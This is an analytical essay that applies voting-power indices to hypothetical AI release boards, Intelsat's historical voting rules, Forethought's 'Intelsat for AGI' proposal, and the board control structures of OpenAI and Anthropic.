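So far, each member has voted independently. On the four-member board with a quota of 51, A is decisive unless B, C and D all vote the same way, so A has no power if those three agree to vote as a bloc. The table counts the sixteen possible patterns of the members' preferences, assuming the bloc adopts the position that at least two of its members prefer.

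| Member | Gets its way, no bloc | Gets its way, with the bloc | Penrose–Banzhaf index, no bloc | Penrose–Banzhaf index, with the bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 3/4 | 0 |
| B, C or D | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Zwillinger quotes Gelman's remark that joining a coalition generally helps those inside it and hurts those outside. The bloc has that effect here, but only if its members always vote as agreed. It changes the result in six of the sixteen patterns, and in each of them one of its members would prefer the original result. For example, if A and D favour a release while B and C oppose it, A and D have enough votes to approve it, but the agreement obliges D to vote no. D could get the release approved by breaking the agreement, and A would have good reason to pay D to do so.

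Zwillinger extends the Penrose–Banzhaf index to blocs whose members follow a leader only some of the time. By a similar calculation, if an outvoted member of this bloc keeps to the agreement with probability p, A's chance of being decisive is ¾ × (1 − p). If p is ⅔, A is still decisive in a quarter of all votes, as often as B, C or D would be without a bloc.

A partial bloc can mainly benefit a member who has not joined it. Suppose that only B and C vote together. The board then has blocs of 45, 45 and 10 votes, and any two of them can win. D's chance of being decisive doubles from 1/4 to 1/2. B and C's combined Shapley–Shubik power stays at 1/3, but their combined share of the prize under the nucleolus falls from 2/5 to 1/3.

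B might instead buy C's entire stake. This produces the same three blocs, but B now controls both sets of votes, and its Shapley–Shubik index doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. Aziz and colleagues show that, by this index, taking over another member's votes always benefits the buyer. By the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, the buyer may not benefit, and taking over a small member can benefit it more than taking over a large one.

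Petróczy describes a 2005 study in which Strand and Rapkin calculated how hypothetical regional blocs would change power on the International Monetary Fund's Executive Board. The United States stayed dominant in nearly all cases, but a unified European bloc could rival or surpass it. Asian countries could rarely match the United States even as a group, except in a wider Asia-Pacific bloc that the United States would dominate. European members of a consortium modelled on Intelsat could also have to choose whether to vote separately or together.

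Members may also vote alike without any agreement, for example because they have the same investors. Suppose B, C and D are companies and the same funds own large parts of all three. If B proposes a release that would mostly take customers from C and D, the funds would gain little and may press all three companies to oppose it. If a release would raise the value of the whole industry, the funds may press all three to support it. Leech similarly expects all shareholders in a single company to vote the same way on a measure that would clearly raise the share price.

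That reasoning shows how common investors could align votes, but not how often they would. Leech adds that questions with such clear answers rarely come to a vote. Shareholders usually vote when the consequences are uncertain, as in a choice between two mergers, so investors with the same interest can disagree. Company managers may also resist their shareholders or never hear from them about a particular release.

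Even imperfect agreement among B, C and D can greatly reduce A's influence. A is decisive exactly when they split, and in any split two of the three pairs among them disagree. So if each pair disagrees equally often, A's chance of being decisive is one and a half times the chance that a given pair disagrees.

| How often each pair among B, C and D agrees | A's chance of being decisive, quota 51 |
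|---|---|
| 50% (coin tossing) | 75% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 100% | 0% |

An analyst assessing a release board would therefore need to look at who owns and advises the members as well as their votes. Two boards with identical charters could give their largest investor very different amounts of influence.

### Splitting one stake among several members

A member might also try to gain power by dividing its stake between affiliates that join the board as separate members. Aziz and colleagues call this a false-name manipulation. In their example, three members have two votes each, and one of them splits into two affiliates with one vote each.

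| Quota | Power before the split, both indices | Affiliates' combined Shapley–Shubik power | Affiliates' combined normalised Penrose–Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 of 6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 of 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At a quota of 6, every member has a veto. A member that splits into two affiliates goes from holding one of three vetoes to holding two of four, so the affiliates' combined power rises from 1/3 to 1/2. At a quota of 5, the same split reduces the member's power. The other two members have only four votes between them, so they needed this member's support before the split, but afterwards either affiliate's support is enough.

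These examples reach the limits that Aziz and colleagues prove for splitting in two. In a body that begins with n members, the affiliates' combined Shapley–Shubik power is between 2/(n + 1) and 2n/(n + 1) times the original member's power. With three members, splitting can therefore raise or lower power by at most half. By the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, splitting can at most double power, while the possible loss grows with the size of the body.

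One of their examples of a large loss of power has the same structure as the body with two large members. A single member with 80 of the 101 votes would be a dictator. If it split into two independent members with 40 votes each, their combined power would be 52.2% by the Shapley–Shubik index and 35.1% by the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index. The small members would gain all the power the original member lost, because they would decide every question on which the two new members disagreed.

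Gafni and colleagues study a game in which every big member chooses how to divide its votes, and its payoff is the total power of its parts. We can apply this to the two members with 40 votes each by letting each either stay whole or split into 40 one-vote members. The table gives a member's Shapley–Shubik power for each combination of choices.

| The member's choice | The other large member stays whole | The other large member splits |
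|---|---|---|
| Stay whole | 26.1% | 64.5% |
| Split | 23.3% | 39.6% |

The two members face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by staying whole, whatever the other does, but if both stay whole, each gets 26.1%, while each would get 39.6% if both split.

Gafni and colleagues also prove that however the big members split, their combined Shapley–Shubik power cannot exceed twice their share of the votes. They conjecture that splitting never reduces the big members' combined power by more than half, and an exhaustive search of small voting games supports this. No similar limit applies to losses measured by the Penrose–Banzhaf index, or to one big member's losses when others split too.

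The main objection to treating these results as a threat is that two affiliates with the same owner would usually vote together. In the unanimity example, the owner can block any proposal but cannot pass one alone, both before and after the split, so its influence over the decision doesn't change. Gafni and colleagues accept this, but argue that splitting still matters for extracting money or other benefits. Even that seems to require the other members to treat the affiliates as separate bargainers, because members who know that one owner controls both have no reason to pay it twice for what is effectively one veto.

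Secrecy is therefore important. Aziz and colleagues note that false names are almost impossible to detect in open, anonymous settings such as the internet. A release board would probably have only a few members, all known governments or companies, so hiding an affiliate would be harder, though a chain of holding companies might still conceal one. The difficulty of finding out whether a profitable split exists would offer little protection, because the problem is NP-hard in general but feasible when the numbers of votes are small, as they would be on a board that votes in whole percentages.

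Splitting would give A more influence if the charter counted members as well as votes, as the early EEC Council did for some decisions. If a release board required the support of three members and 51 votes, A could split into three affiliates and meet the member requirement by itself. It would then need the support of only one other member, instead of two, to approve a release. To prevent this, the charter would have to count all members under common control as one.

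## Who would control releases under the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal?

Under Forethought's proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would have 52% of the equity and could decide most questions alone. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) Deploying a model or releasing its weights would take two-thirds of the votes, so the US would seem to need partners. But the proposal doesn't make clear which equity carries votes or whether a minimum number of founding countries must also agree, and both points affect whether the US would need them. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the proposal in January 2026, drawing heavily on the satellite organisation Intelsat, where one member also had a majority of the votes.

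### Intelsat's first voting rules

Intelsat owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The US had the technology to build such a network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US chose an international project mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and to avoid a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. The US also wanted a quick agreement, so it negotiated with a small group. The European countries bargained as a bloc, and the US insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

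The 1964 interim agreement gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs and ownership and its number of votes. The quotas were based on estimates of international telephone traffic. These estimates also included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of places such as Hawaii and Guam. The annex to the agreement lists 19 members (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966).

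| Member | Original quota |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten smaller European members together | 5.7 |

Forethought puts the American quota at 60.1, but this is probably a slip for 61.0. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note from the American Society of International Law, gives 61.0, and the list of quotas adds up to 100 only with that figure. It also fits the guarantee that the US received. Existing members' quotas shrank in proportion when others joined, but newcomers could never have more than 17% between them, so the US kept at least 83% of 61.0, or 50.6. With 60.1, it could have fallen just below half.

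Ordinary matters needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the US could pass or block them alone once a meeting had begun. But a meeting had a quorum only if the members present besides the US had at least 8.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the US could have held a valid meeting with those three even if every European member had stayed away.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed wider support, including the choice of satellite system, the budget, large contracts and the charges for using the network. The members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member. That was the US, with 61 votes, so it needed 12.5 of the other members' 39 votes to pass a decision. It also had a veto, because the others' 39 votes were far below the required 73.5.

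Under the original quotas, the only pairs that could supply the 12.5 votes alone were the United Kingdom with France and the United Kingdom with West Germany. France and West Germany together were 0.3 short. Canada, Australia and Japan together needed another 4 votes from Europe, so the Europeans could block a decision only if almost all of them voted together. The United Kingdom, France or West Germany could each supply those 4 votes by siding with the US and those three, and so could Italy and Switzerland together.

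If members had not agreed within 60 days on certain decisions needed to get the first satellites working, the number of votes the US needed from other members fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had just enough votes to meet the lower requirement. The United Kingdom, the second-largest member, was a tenth of a vote short of meeting it alone. Forethought concludes that this rule stopped the Europeans from blocking such decisions permanently while still requiring the US to find some allied support.

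These calculations hold only for the original members. The requirements of 12.5 and 8.5 votes stayed fixed as new members joined, while the old members' quotas shrank. Once newcomers had about 4.4% of the votes, they, Canada, Australia and Japan could supply 12.5 votes without any of the original European members. If newcomers reached their limit of 17%, they could supply all 12.5 themselves. Adding members therefore gave the US more possible partners and weakened the Europeans' joint veto, even though it reduced the American share of the votes.

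The requirement also rose and fell with the largest member's share, so the US would still have needed 12.5 votes from others if it had taken a larger quota. But under a fixed two-thirds rule, each vote the largest member gains is one fewer it needs from its partners.

The US had further influence through the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), the private American company that signed for it. COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the system for the other members. Under the treaty, it prepared the budgets and recommended which kind of satellite to build, so it had a lot of influence over what the members voted on. But members could not easily use their voting power for financial gain. They received returns on capital in proportion to their quotas, and when competing bids were equally good, contracts were supposed to be distributed roughly in line with the quotas.

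Forethought reports that most decisions were unanimous. We can't infer from this how much influence the smaller members had. The US may have changed its proposals to win them over, or they may have seen no point in opposing a member that could outvote them.

### How the US lost its majority

The US got favourable terms in 1964 partly by promising to negotiate a permanent agreement later. Everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position. According to Forethought, the US was willing to give up some later influence for control over the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and ended the American majority.

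The text published by Malta's foreign ministry sets out the new rules. Members' votes still depended on their use of the system, but no member of the Board of Governors could cast more than 40% of them. The other Governors divided any excess equally. If the Board could not agree unanimously, it could pass a substantive decision in either of two ways:

- at least four Governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it
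- all the Governors except at most three supported it, whatever their votes.

With 40% of the votes, the US could still prevent the other members from reaching two-thirds. But it no longer had a veto, because it could not stop a decision that all but three Governors supported. It needed at least three other Governors to join it in blocking anything.

To see how much the second route matters, consider a simplified board in which one Governor has 40% of the votes and twenty others have 3% each.

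| Measure of the largest member's power | Two-thirds route only | Both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 100% | 31% |
| Shapley–Shubik | 57% | 43% |

With only the two-thirds route, the largest member has a veto, so its nucleolus share is the whole prize. With both routes, any eighteen of the others can win without it, and its nucleolus share falls to 9/29, which is less than its share of the votes. Its Shapley–Shubik index changes less because it is still pivotal whenever between nine and seventeen others join before it.

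Intelsat is thus a precedent for a temporary American majority. Forethought's draft treaty for the AGI project would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The precedent may be less reassuring for AI, because Forethought warns that the US may be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead in AI is growing. Also, if the interim board releases a model's weights, a later board with fairer votes cannot take them back.

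### The equity and the votes

The proposal names nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: the US, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important suppliers to the chip industry. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope that China will join later, though Taiwan could also join later.

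| Holder | Equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Only if the buyer is a country |

A country is in good standing if it has neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked members. Half of the 10% would be split equally among these countries, and half in proportion to population. The draft treaty lists a say in decisions as a benefit of membership, but not as a benefit for non-members in good standing.

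Even if this equity carries votes, most of the countries that receive it might have no governor to cast them. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors. If every country qualified for the reserved equity, India, with about 18% of the world's population, would receive roughly 0.9%. Smaller countries would receive far less. Intelsat let small members combine their quotas to share a seat, but Forethought's proposal doesn't mention this. New Zealand might also fall below 1%, depending on how the eight founders divided their 15%.

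A simple majority would settle ordinary decisions, so the US would be a dictator on them. Major decisions would need two-thirds. The draft treaty's list of these includes

- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- limits on the values and goals that developers give the AI
- which company develops it
- whether a country is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty.

The US could always block the withdrawal of a model already in use, as A could on the four-member board at a quota of 67. If withdrawal counts as an ordinary decision, the US could also withdraw a model on its own. The draft treaty doesn't specify who would settle disputes over whether a decision is ordinary or major. At Intelsat after 1973, the chairman ruled on whether a question was substantive, and two-thirds of the Governors voting could overrule him, with each Governor casting one vote.

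### Two-thirds of which votes?

Forethought does not calculate the members' voting power, so the figures below come from applying the indices to its percentages. The first figures use the draft treaty's rule, which requires only two-thirds of the votes.

If all 100 points of equity carry votes, the US needs another 14⅔ points from the other members' 48. It has a veto because those 48 points cannot reach two-thirds without it. As the only veto member, it receives the whole prize under the nucleolus. If the other members are many and small, its Shapley–Shubik index is

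1 − 14⅔ / 48 = 69%,

because it is pivotal unless it joins before members with 14⅔ points have done so. This is close to Intelsat's original arrangement. The US needed 32% of the other members' votes then and would need 31% of them here.

But some of the equity will probably carry no votes, since companies may buy part of the 23%. If the board counts only voting equity, each point sold to a company lowers the total needed for two-thirds. The US's 52 points are exactly two-thirds of 78, so if 22 or more points carry no vote, the US is a dictator on releases as well.

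The US could have enough votes to act alone on the first day. Buyers would acquire the 23% in stages, so voting countries might own none of it at the start. The founders and the countries in good standing would then hold 77 points, and the US would have 67.5% of them. If the equity of countries in good standing carried no votes either, the US would have 77.6%. In that case, countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points before the US needed anyone's support.

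The result is very different if the two-thirds threshold applies to all the equity, including the part that cannot vote. Equity without a vote then has the same effect as a vote against. If only the founders could vote, they would together hold 67 points and need 66⅔, so any founder with more than a third of a point would have a veto.

| Equity that can vote | Two-thirds of what? | Extra points the US needs | US position | US Shapley–Shubik index |
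|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 100 | 14.7 of 48 | Veto member | 69% |
| 88.5, with companies owning half of the 23 | 88.5 | 7 of 36.5 | Veto member | 81% |
| 77, founders and countries in good standing | 77 | None | Dictator | 100% |
| 67, founders only | 67 | None | Dictator | 100% |
| 77, founders and countries in good standing | 100 | 14.7 of 25 | Veto member | 41% |
| 67, founders only | 100 | 14.7 of 15 | One of nine veto members | 11% |

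The 69%, 81% and 41% figures assume that the other voters are many and small. The 11% figure assumes that each founder has more than a third of a point. The nucleolus gives the US all the power in every row except the last, where it gives each founder a ninth.

The proposal's wording supports more than one of these readings. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of "vote share", which suggests counting only equity that votes. But the main text gives the US 52% of the votes, which would be true only if all the equity voted or if the US share of the votes were fixed separately. The founders could also redistribute the votes that the companies' shares don't carry, as Intelsat later did with votes above its 40% limit. Without such a provision, selling shares to companies could give the US control over releases without anyone having decided to do so.

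If the US held two-thirds of the counted votes, it could also amend the treaty alone and decide which countries were in good standing. The voting rule would then not prevent it from removing any protection the other members had negotiated.

Even if the US did need partners under the draft treaty, those partners would not have to be founders. Countries that had bought 14⅔ of the 23 points could join the US in approving a release even if all eight other founders objected. The draft treaty sets no limit on how much a single country can buy, so one large buyer, such as China, might be able to approve releases with the US.

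### What the founders' condition changes

Unlike the draft treaty, the main text of the proposal also requires at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. With nine founders, that means six, so the US needs the agreement of five of the other eight, however many votes it has.

The condition makes the US depend on both groups of founders, the other four Five Eyes countries and the four chip suppliers. The US needs at least five of these eight countries, so neither group is enough on its own. Any four of the eight can block a release, even if they hold very little equity between them. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, a blocking group needs more than 33⅓ points. The eight have 15 in total, so they cannot block a release if everyone else sides with the US.

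The US may also need votes from outside the founding group. Suppose that all the equity carries votes and that the eight other founders hold 1.875 points each.

| Other founders in favour | Points in favour, with the US | Points still needed from outside the founders |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.0 | None |
| 7 | 65.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 63.3 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 61.4 | 5.3 |
| 4 or fewer | 59.5 or less | Cannot pass |

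Without outside support, the US needs all eight other founders, because the founders together hold 67%, only a third of a percentage point above the requirement. If the shares are unequal, the US does not need a founder that holds less than that margin. New Zealand could be such a founder if the equity were divided by the size of the founders' economies.

The condition greatly reduces American power by two of the three measures. The figures in the next table assume that, where outside equity carries voting rights, it belongs to many small voters.

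| Rule for a release | Nucleolus | Shapley–Shubik | Penrose–Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all equity | 100% | 69% | Nearly 100% |
| The same, with the founders' condition | 100% | 44% | 36% |
| Two-thirds of voting equity, where the US has enough alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with the founders' condition | 100% | 44% | 36% |

The US has at least five other founders ahead of it in a random order of the nine if it comes sixth or later, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 4/9, or 44%. If each of the other eight founders is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, at least five of them vote for it in 93 of 256 cases, or 36%. The two-thirds requirement hardly affects either figure, because a proposal backed by the US and five other founders nearly always has enough votes too.

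Countries that buy equity later and countries in good standing could together have 33% of the votes. Under the draft treaty's rule, these outsiders' combined Shapley–Shubik power would be about 21% if all members except the US were small. With the founders' condition, it falls below 0.1%. An outsider's vote is decisive only when the US and at least five other founders agree but still lack enough votes. In the random orders the index uses, enough outsiders have almost always joined by the time that many founders have. Outsiders could still matter if they opposed a release together, but this is very unlikely in a random order. If they all refused, the US would need the support of every other founder with more than a third of a percentage point of the votes.

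The change doesn't affect the nucleolus, because the US remains the only veto member. The nucleolus still assigns the other founders zero, although any four of them could stop a release they all considered dangerous.

The 36% figure assumes that the other founders vote by coin toss, but they are American allies and would probably side with the US more than half the time. If at least five of them usually agreed with the US, the condition would rarely block a release it wanted. The condition protects the founders when they disagree with the US, and how often they would disagree depends on politics rather than the voting rules.

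### Control outside the vote

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. Half of the computing power would be on American soil, but leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

These measures could matter more than the voting rule. Suppose the US has two-thirds of the counted votes and approves a release alone. If the model weights are still encrypted, the US must also persuade five other founders to help decrypt them, which gives the other founders back the protection that the draft treaty omits. But the safeguard works only while the US lacks a usable copy. Developers and data centres must be able to run the model, so the safeguard's value depends on whether they can do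 so without exposing the model weights.

If any founder can use the kill switches alone, each can stop a model from running in the project's data centres, regardless of how much equity it holds. This power is much cruder than a vote because it could also interrupt every other use of the computers. It would not stop others from running the model elsewhere if they had already copied the weights. The draft treaty includes neither the encryption nor the kill switches, so countries that signed it as written would be relying on votes.

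Some founders could exert pressure through the supply chain. Forethought notes that ASML, a Dutch company, makes equipment that is currently essential for producing advanced chips. The Netherlands might have only 1 or 2 percent of the equity, but threatening to withhold that equipment could give it more influence over the US than its votes would. This leverage would weaken if the US built up its own suppliers or already had enough chips.

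### Why give the US a majority?

Forethought proposes leaving ordinary decisions to the US mainly because this makes the project more feasible. The US leads in AI and has great economic and political power, so it is unlikely to join a project in which others can routinely outvote it. Forethought thinks the most likely alternative is American domination without an international project. Leaving ordinary decisions to the US should also make them faster. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the central idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over only a few decisions, which would secure most of the benefits of an international project with less bureaucracy.

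This argument gives the US a reason to accept the plan. Forethought argues that other countries have a reason too, because they would otherwise have little control over AGI and might lose their power altogether. It suggests they form a coalition before negotiating, as the Europeans did over Intelsat, to get better terms. In return, they could offer the US money, skilled people and a secure supply of chips.

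The feasibility argument is stronger for budgets and day-to-day management than for releases. One of the proposal's stated aims is that no single country should control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and it describes the rules for major decisions as meaningful constraints on the US. A rule that lets the US approve releases and amend the treaty on its own would defeat that aim. The founders' condition is therefore probably missing from the draft treaty by oversight, especially since MacAskill presents the proposal as unfinished and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

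### Other ways to decide on releases

Intelsat's formula would avoid the problem created by non-voting equity. If a release needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share of the counted votes, the US could not act alone however much equity companies bought. If only 77 of the 100 points carried votes, for example, the US would have 67.5% of the vote and need 80%. If all 100 points carried votes, the requirement would be 64.5%, slightly lower than two-thirds.

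The 1973 rules would reduce American power further. With its votes capped at 40%, the US would need 44% of the other members' votes (26⅔ of 60 points) to reach two-thirds, compared with 31% under Forethought's proposal when all equity votes. The second route would also let nearly all the other governors together approve a release without the US. That would give them more influence, but it would remove a safeguard if the US had the best evidence that a model was dangerous.

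A consortium could also require an approval that does not depend on investment. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) discusses a partnership between the US, its allies and companies to train frontier models. For domestic regulation, he suggests that governments could eventually decide whether to authorise a model's deployment based on independent tests. If members of an "Intelsat for AGI" kept such powers at home, each could refuse deployment in its own market even after losing the consortium's vote. A member could do little about weights released elsewhere, because people in its territory could obtain copies from abroad.

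## Do votes follow ownership at the companies that release frontier models?

Members of an "Intelsat for AGI" would vote on releases, but shareholders in an AI company usually don't. They elect directors, and the directors, a committee or the managers decide what to release. A shareholder's votes for directors may be proportional to its investment, but each director has one vote on the board, however many shares elected them.

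### How shares become seats

Suppose a company has nine directors and two shareholders, one with 55% of the shares and one with 45%. Under ordinary voting, shareholders can cast all their votes for one candidate for each seat, so the larger shareholder's nine candidates each get 55% of the votes and fill the whole board.

Under *cumulative voting*, each share carries as many votes as there are seats, and a shareholder can concentrate its votes on a few candidates. Suppose a board has nine seats and two shareholders hold 55 and 45 of the company's 100 shares, which gives them 495 and 405 votes. The smaller shareholder can give about 101 votes to each of four candidates and the larger can give 99 to each of five, so the board splits five to four. If the larger shareholder spread its votes evenly over six candidates, each would get fewer than 83, and all four of its rival's candidates would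 still win. In general, a shareholder can be sure of k seats out of n if it has more than k/(n + 1) of the shares, so one seat out of nine requires just over 10% of the shares.

The seats now roughly match the shares, but if the five directors always vote together, they win every majority vote and the other four are powerless. The four gain influence only if the five sometimes disagree or if a release needs more than five votes. If it needs six, either group can block it. If all nine directors vote independently, it no longer matters who elected them. By the coin-toss measure, each is decisive in 70 of the 256 ways the other eight can vote, or 27%.

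Cumulative voting would not bring power closer to stake on the four-member board either. If A, B, C and D were shareholders with 45, 25, 20 and 10 percent, and each backed as many candidates as it could elect, they would win four, two, two and one of the nine seats, close to their shares of the investment. But if directors vote with whoever elected them, A's four directors need only one other shareholder's directors to reach a majority of five, and the other three shareholders' directors can reach five together without A. The original board has the same winning coalitions at a quota of 51, so B still has no more power than D. Under ordinary voting, A and one ally could fill all nine seats, leaving the other two shareholders with none until the next election.

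### Who owns and who appoints

At OpenAI and Anthropic, votes follow ownership much less closely, because bodies with a minority of the equity, or none, choose most or all of the directors.

| Company | Holder | Share of the equity | Say in choosing directors | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints all of them | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% | Appoints none | October 2025 |
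| OpenAI | Employees and other investors | 47% | Appoint none | October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | The seven founders | Roughly a tenth | At least 50.1% of the votes for the other three | Equity September 2026, votes November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google | About 7% or more each | Probably none | November 2026 |

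The OpenAI percentages come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and describe the company at the end of its restructuring. Shares issued since then may have changed them. The Anthropic equity figures are estimated from its share price and the founders' disclosed holdings.

### OpenAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that develops and sells OpenAI's models. All the owners hold the same type of ordinary stock, but the Foundation also holds Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did in October 2025 but could not appoint any directors.

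The Foundation's control therefore doesn't depend on its investment. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who criticize the restructuring, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board, which they present as a risk to investors. Fortune (2026) equated ownership with control when it wrote that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control".

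Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock or, with an exception for some Class B stock, to create other shares that vote on directors. The memorandum calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole", but it doesn't use that word for the power to remove them. Even if other stockholders could remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

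The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the most important body for releases. Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee an approval right over safety and security decisions. In Coleman's terms, the committee has the power to prevent action but not to initiate it, since it cannot release a model that the company wants to hold back.

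The memorandum also requires the company's directors, when deciding on safety and security, to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. Delaware News (2025) lists the same duty among the conditions that Delaware's attorney general set. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because Microsoft had invested heavily would breach this duty.

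The committee's independence in practice is less certain. When the restructuring closed, all eight of the Foundation's directors except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers who want stronger oversight of OpenAI, notes that the two directors who joined in July 2026 also serve on both boards. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the Foundation, and by September it had not done so. Any committee member apart from Kolter therefore also sat on the board of the company whose releases the committee reviews, so the committee's approval may add little to the company's own.

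### Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

- Class T, which belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. It has no economic rights.
- Class F, a single share that belongs to a company owned by the founders, has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. These include the election of the other directors. It has no economic rights either.
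- Class A, the class on sale to the public, has one vote per share.
- Class N has the same economic rights as Class A but no votes, except where the law requires them. Its holders are mainly strategic business partners.
- Class E, for employees other than the founders, votes only on certain limited matters and has no economic rights.

According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, and Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Both companies fit the description of strategic business partners, so much or all of their stock is probably Class N. If so, each has almost no say in choosing directors, despite having a larger investment than any founder.

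The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 241 million to 245 million Class A shares for each of them at the end of September 2026, including certain stock options. These total 1.7 billion shares, worth about $141 billion at the offer price. The founders own between 9% and 13% of the company, depending on whether we count shares that Anthropic has yet to issue.

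With 50.1% of the votes, the founders' company can decide on its own any general matter that needs a simple majority. Under ordinary voting, it fills all three board seats that the trust doesn't fill, and someone who bought every Class A share on the market could not elect any directors. Cumulative voting would give the other Class A holders one of the three seats. Issuing more shares doesn't reduce the founders' voting power, because Class F always has 50.1% of the total votes.

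Inside the founders' company, votes and voting power match ownership because the founders' stakes are almost identical. Each of the seven founders still involved has one vote on how to use the Class F share and owns between 14.2% and 14.4% of the founders' combined shares. Because their votes are equal, each has one-seventh (14.3%) of the voting power, whatever majority a decision requires.

The trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, so it controls the board only if all four vote together. It chooses them for their independence, and they may disagree. If the three directors elected by the founders vote as a bloc and the trust's four vote separately, the bloc needs only one of the four to win. With 43% of the seats, the bloc then has 60% of the power by the Shapley–Shubik index, and by the Penrose–Banzhaf index it is decisive in 14 of the 16 ways the four can vote.

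NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors it elects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that.

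Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This slows a takeover, because a new majority shareholder has to win more than one annual election to control the board. Staggered terms would also weaken cumulative voting. If a nine-member board elected three directors a year, winning a seat would take just over 25% of the shares instead of just over 10%, and our 45% shareholder would elect three directors rather than four.

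Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October 2026. It is unclear whether the committee can stop a release by itself, as OpenAI's can. Anthropic's directors also have a different duty from OpenAI's. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. They may therefore give investors' stakes some weight, even though investors have few votes.

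### Shares with extra votes at Meta and SpaceX

Other developers separate votes from ownership less completely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces parts of Anthropic's structure to Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Musk, who runs SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. At Meta, each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten. Zuckerberg holds most of the Class B shares.

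Unlike Anthropic's Class F, shares of this kind carry economic rights, so their holder must own part of the company, though that part can be small. If one person's shares have m votes each and everyone else's have one, that person has a majority with any stake above 1/(m + 1). With ten votes per share, just over 9.1% of the company is enough. Someone who owned 13% through such shares would have 60% of the votes and, under ordinary voting, could elect the whole board.

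A founder in that position who is also chief executive has the formal power to choose the directors who are supposed to supervise the chief executive, and those directors know that the founder can replace them. The founder can also release a model without anyone else's agreement, unless the law or the company's rules require it.

### Who decided on releases in 2026

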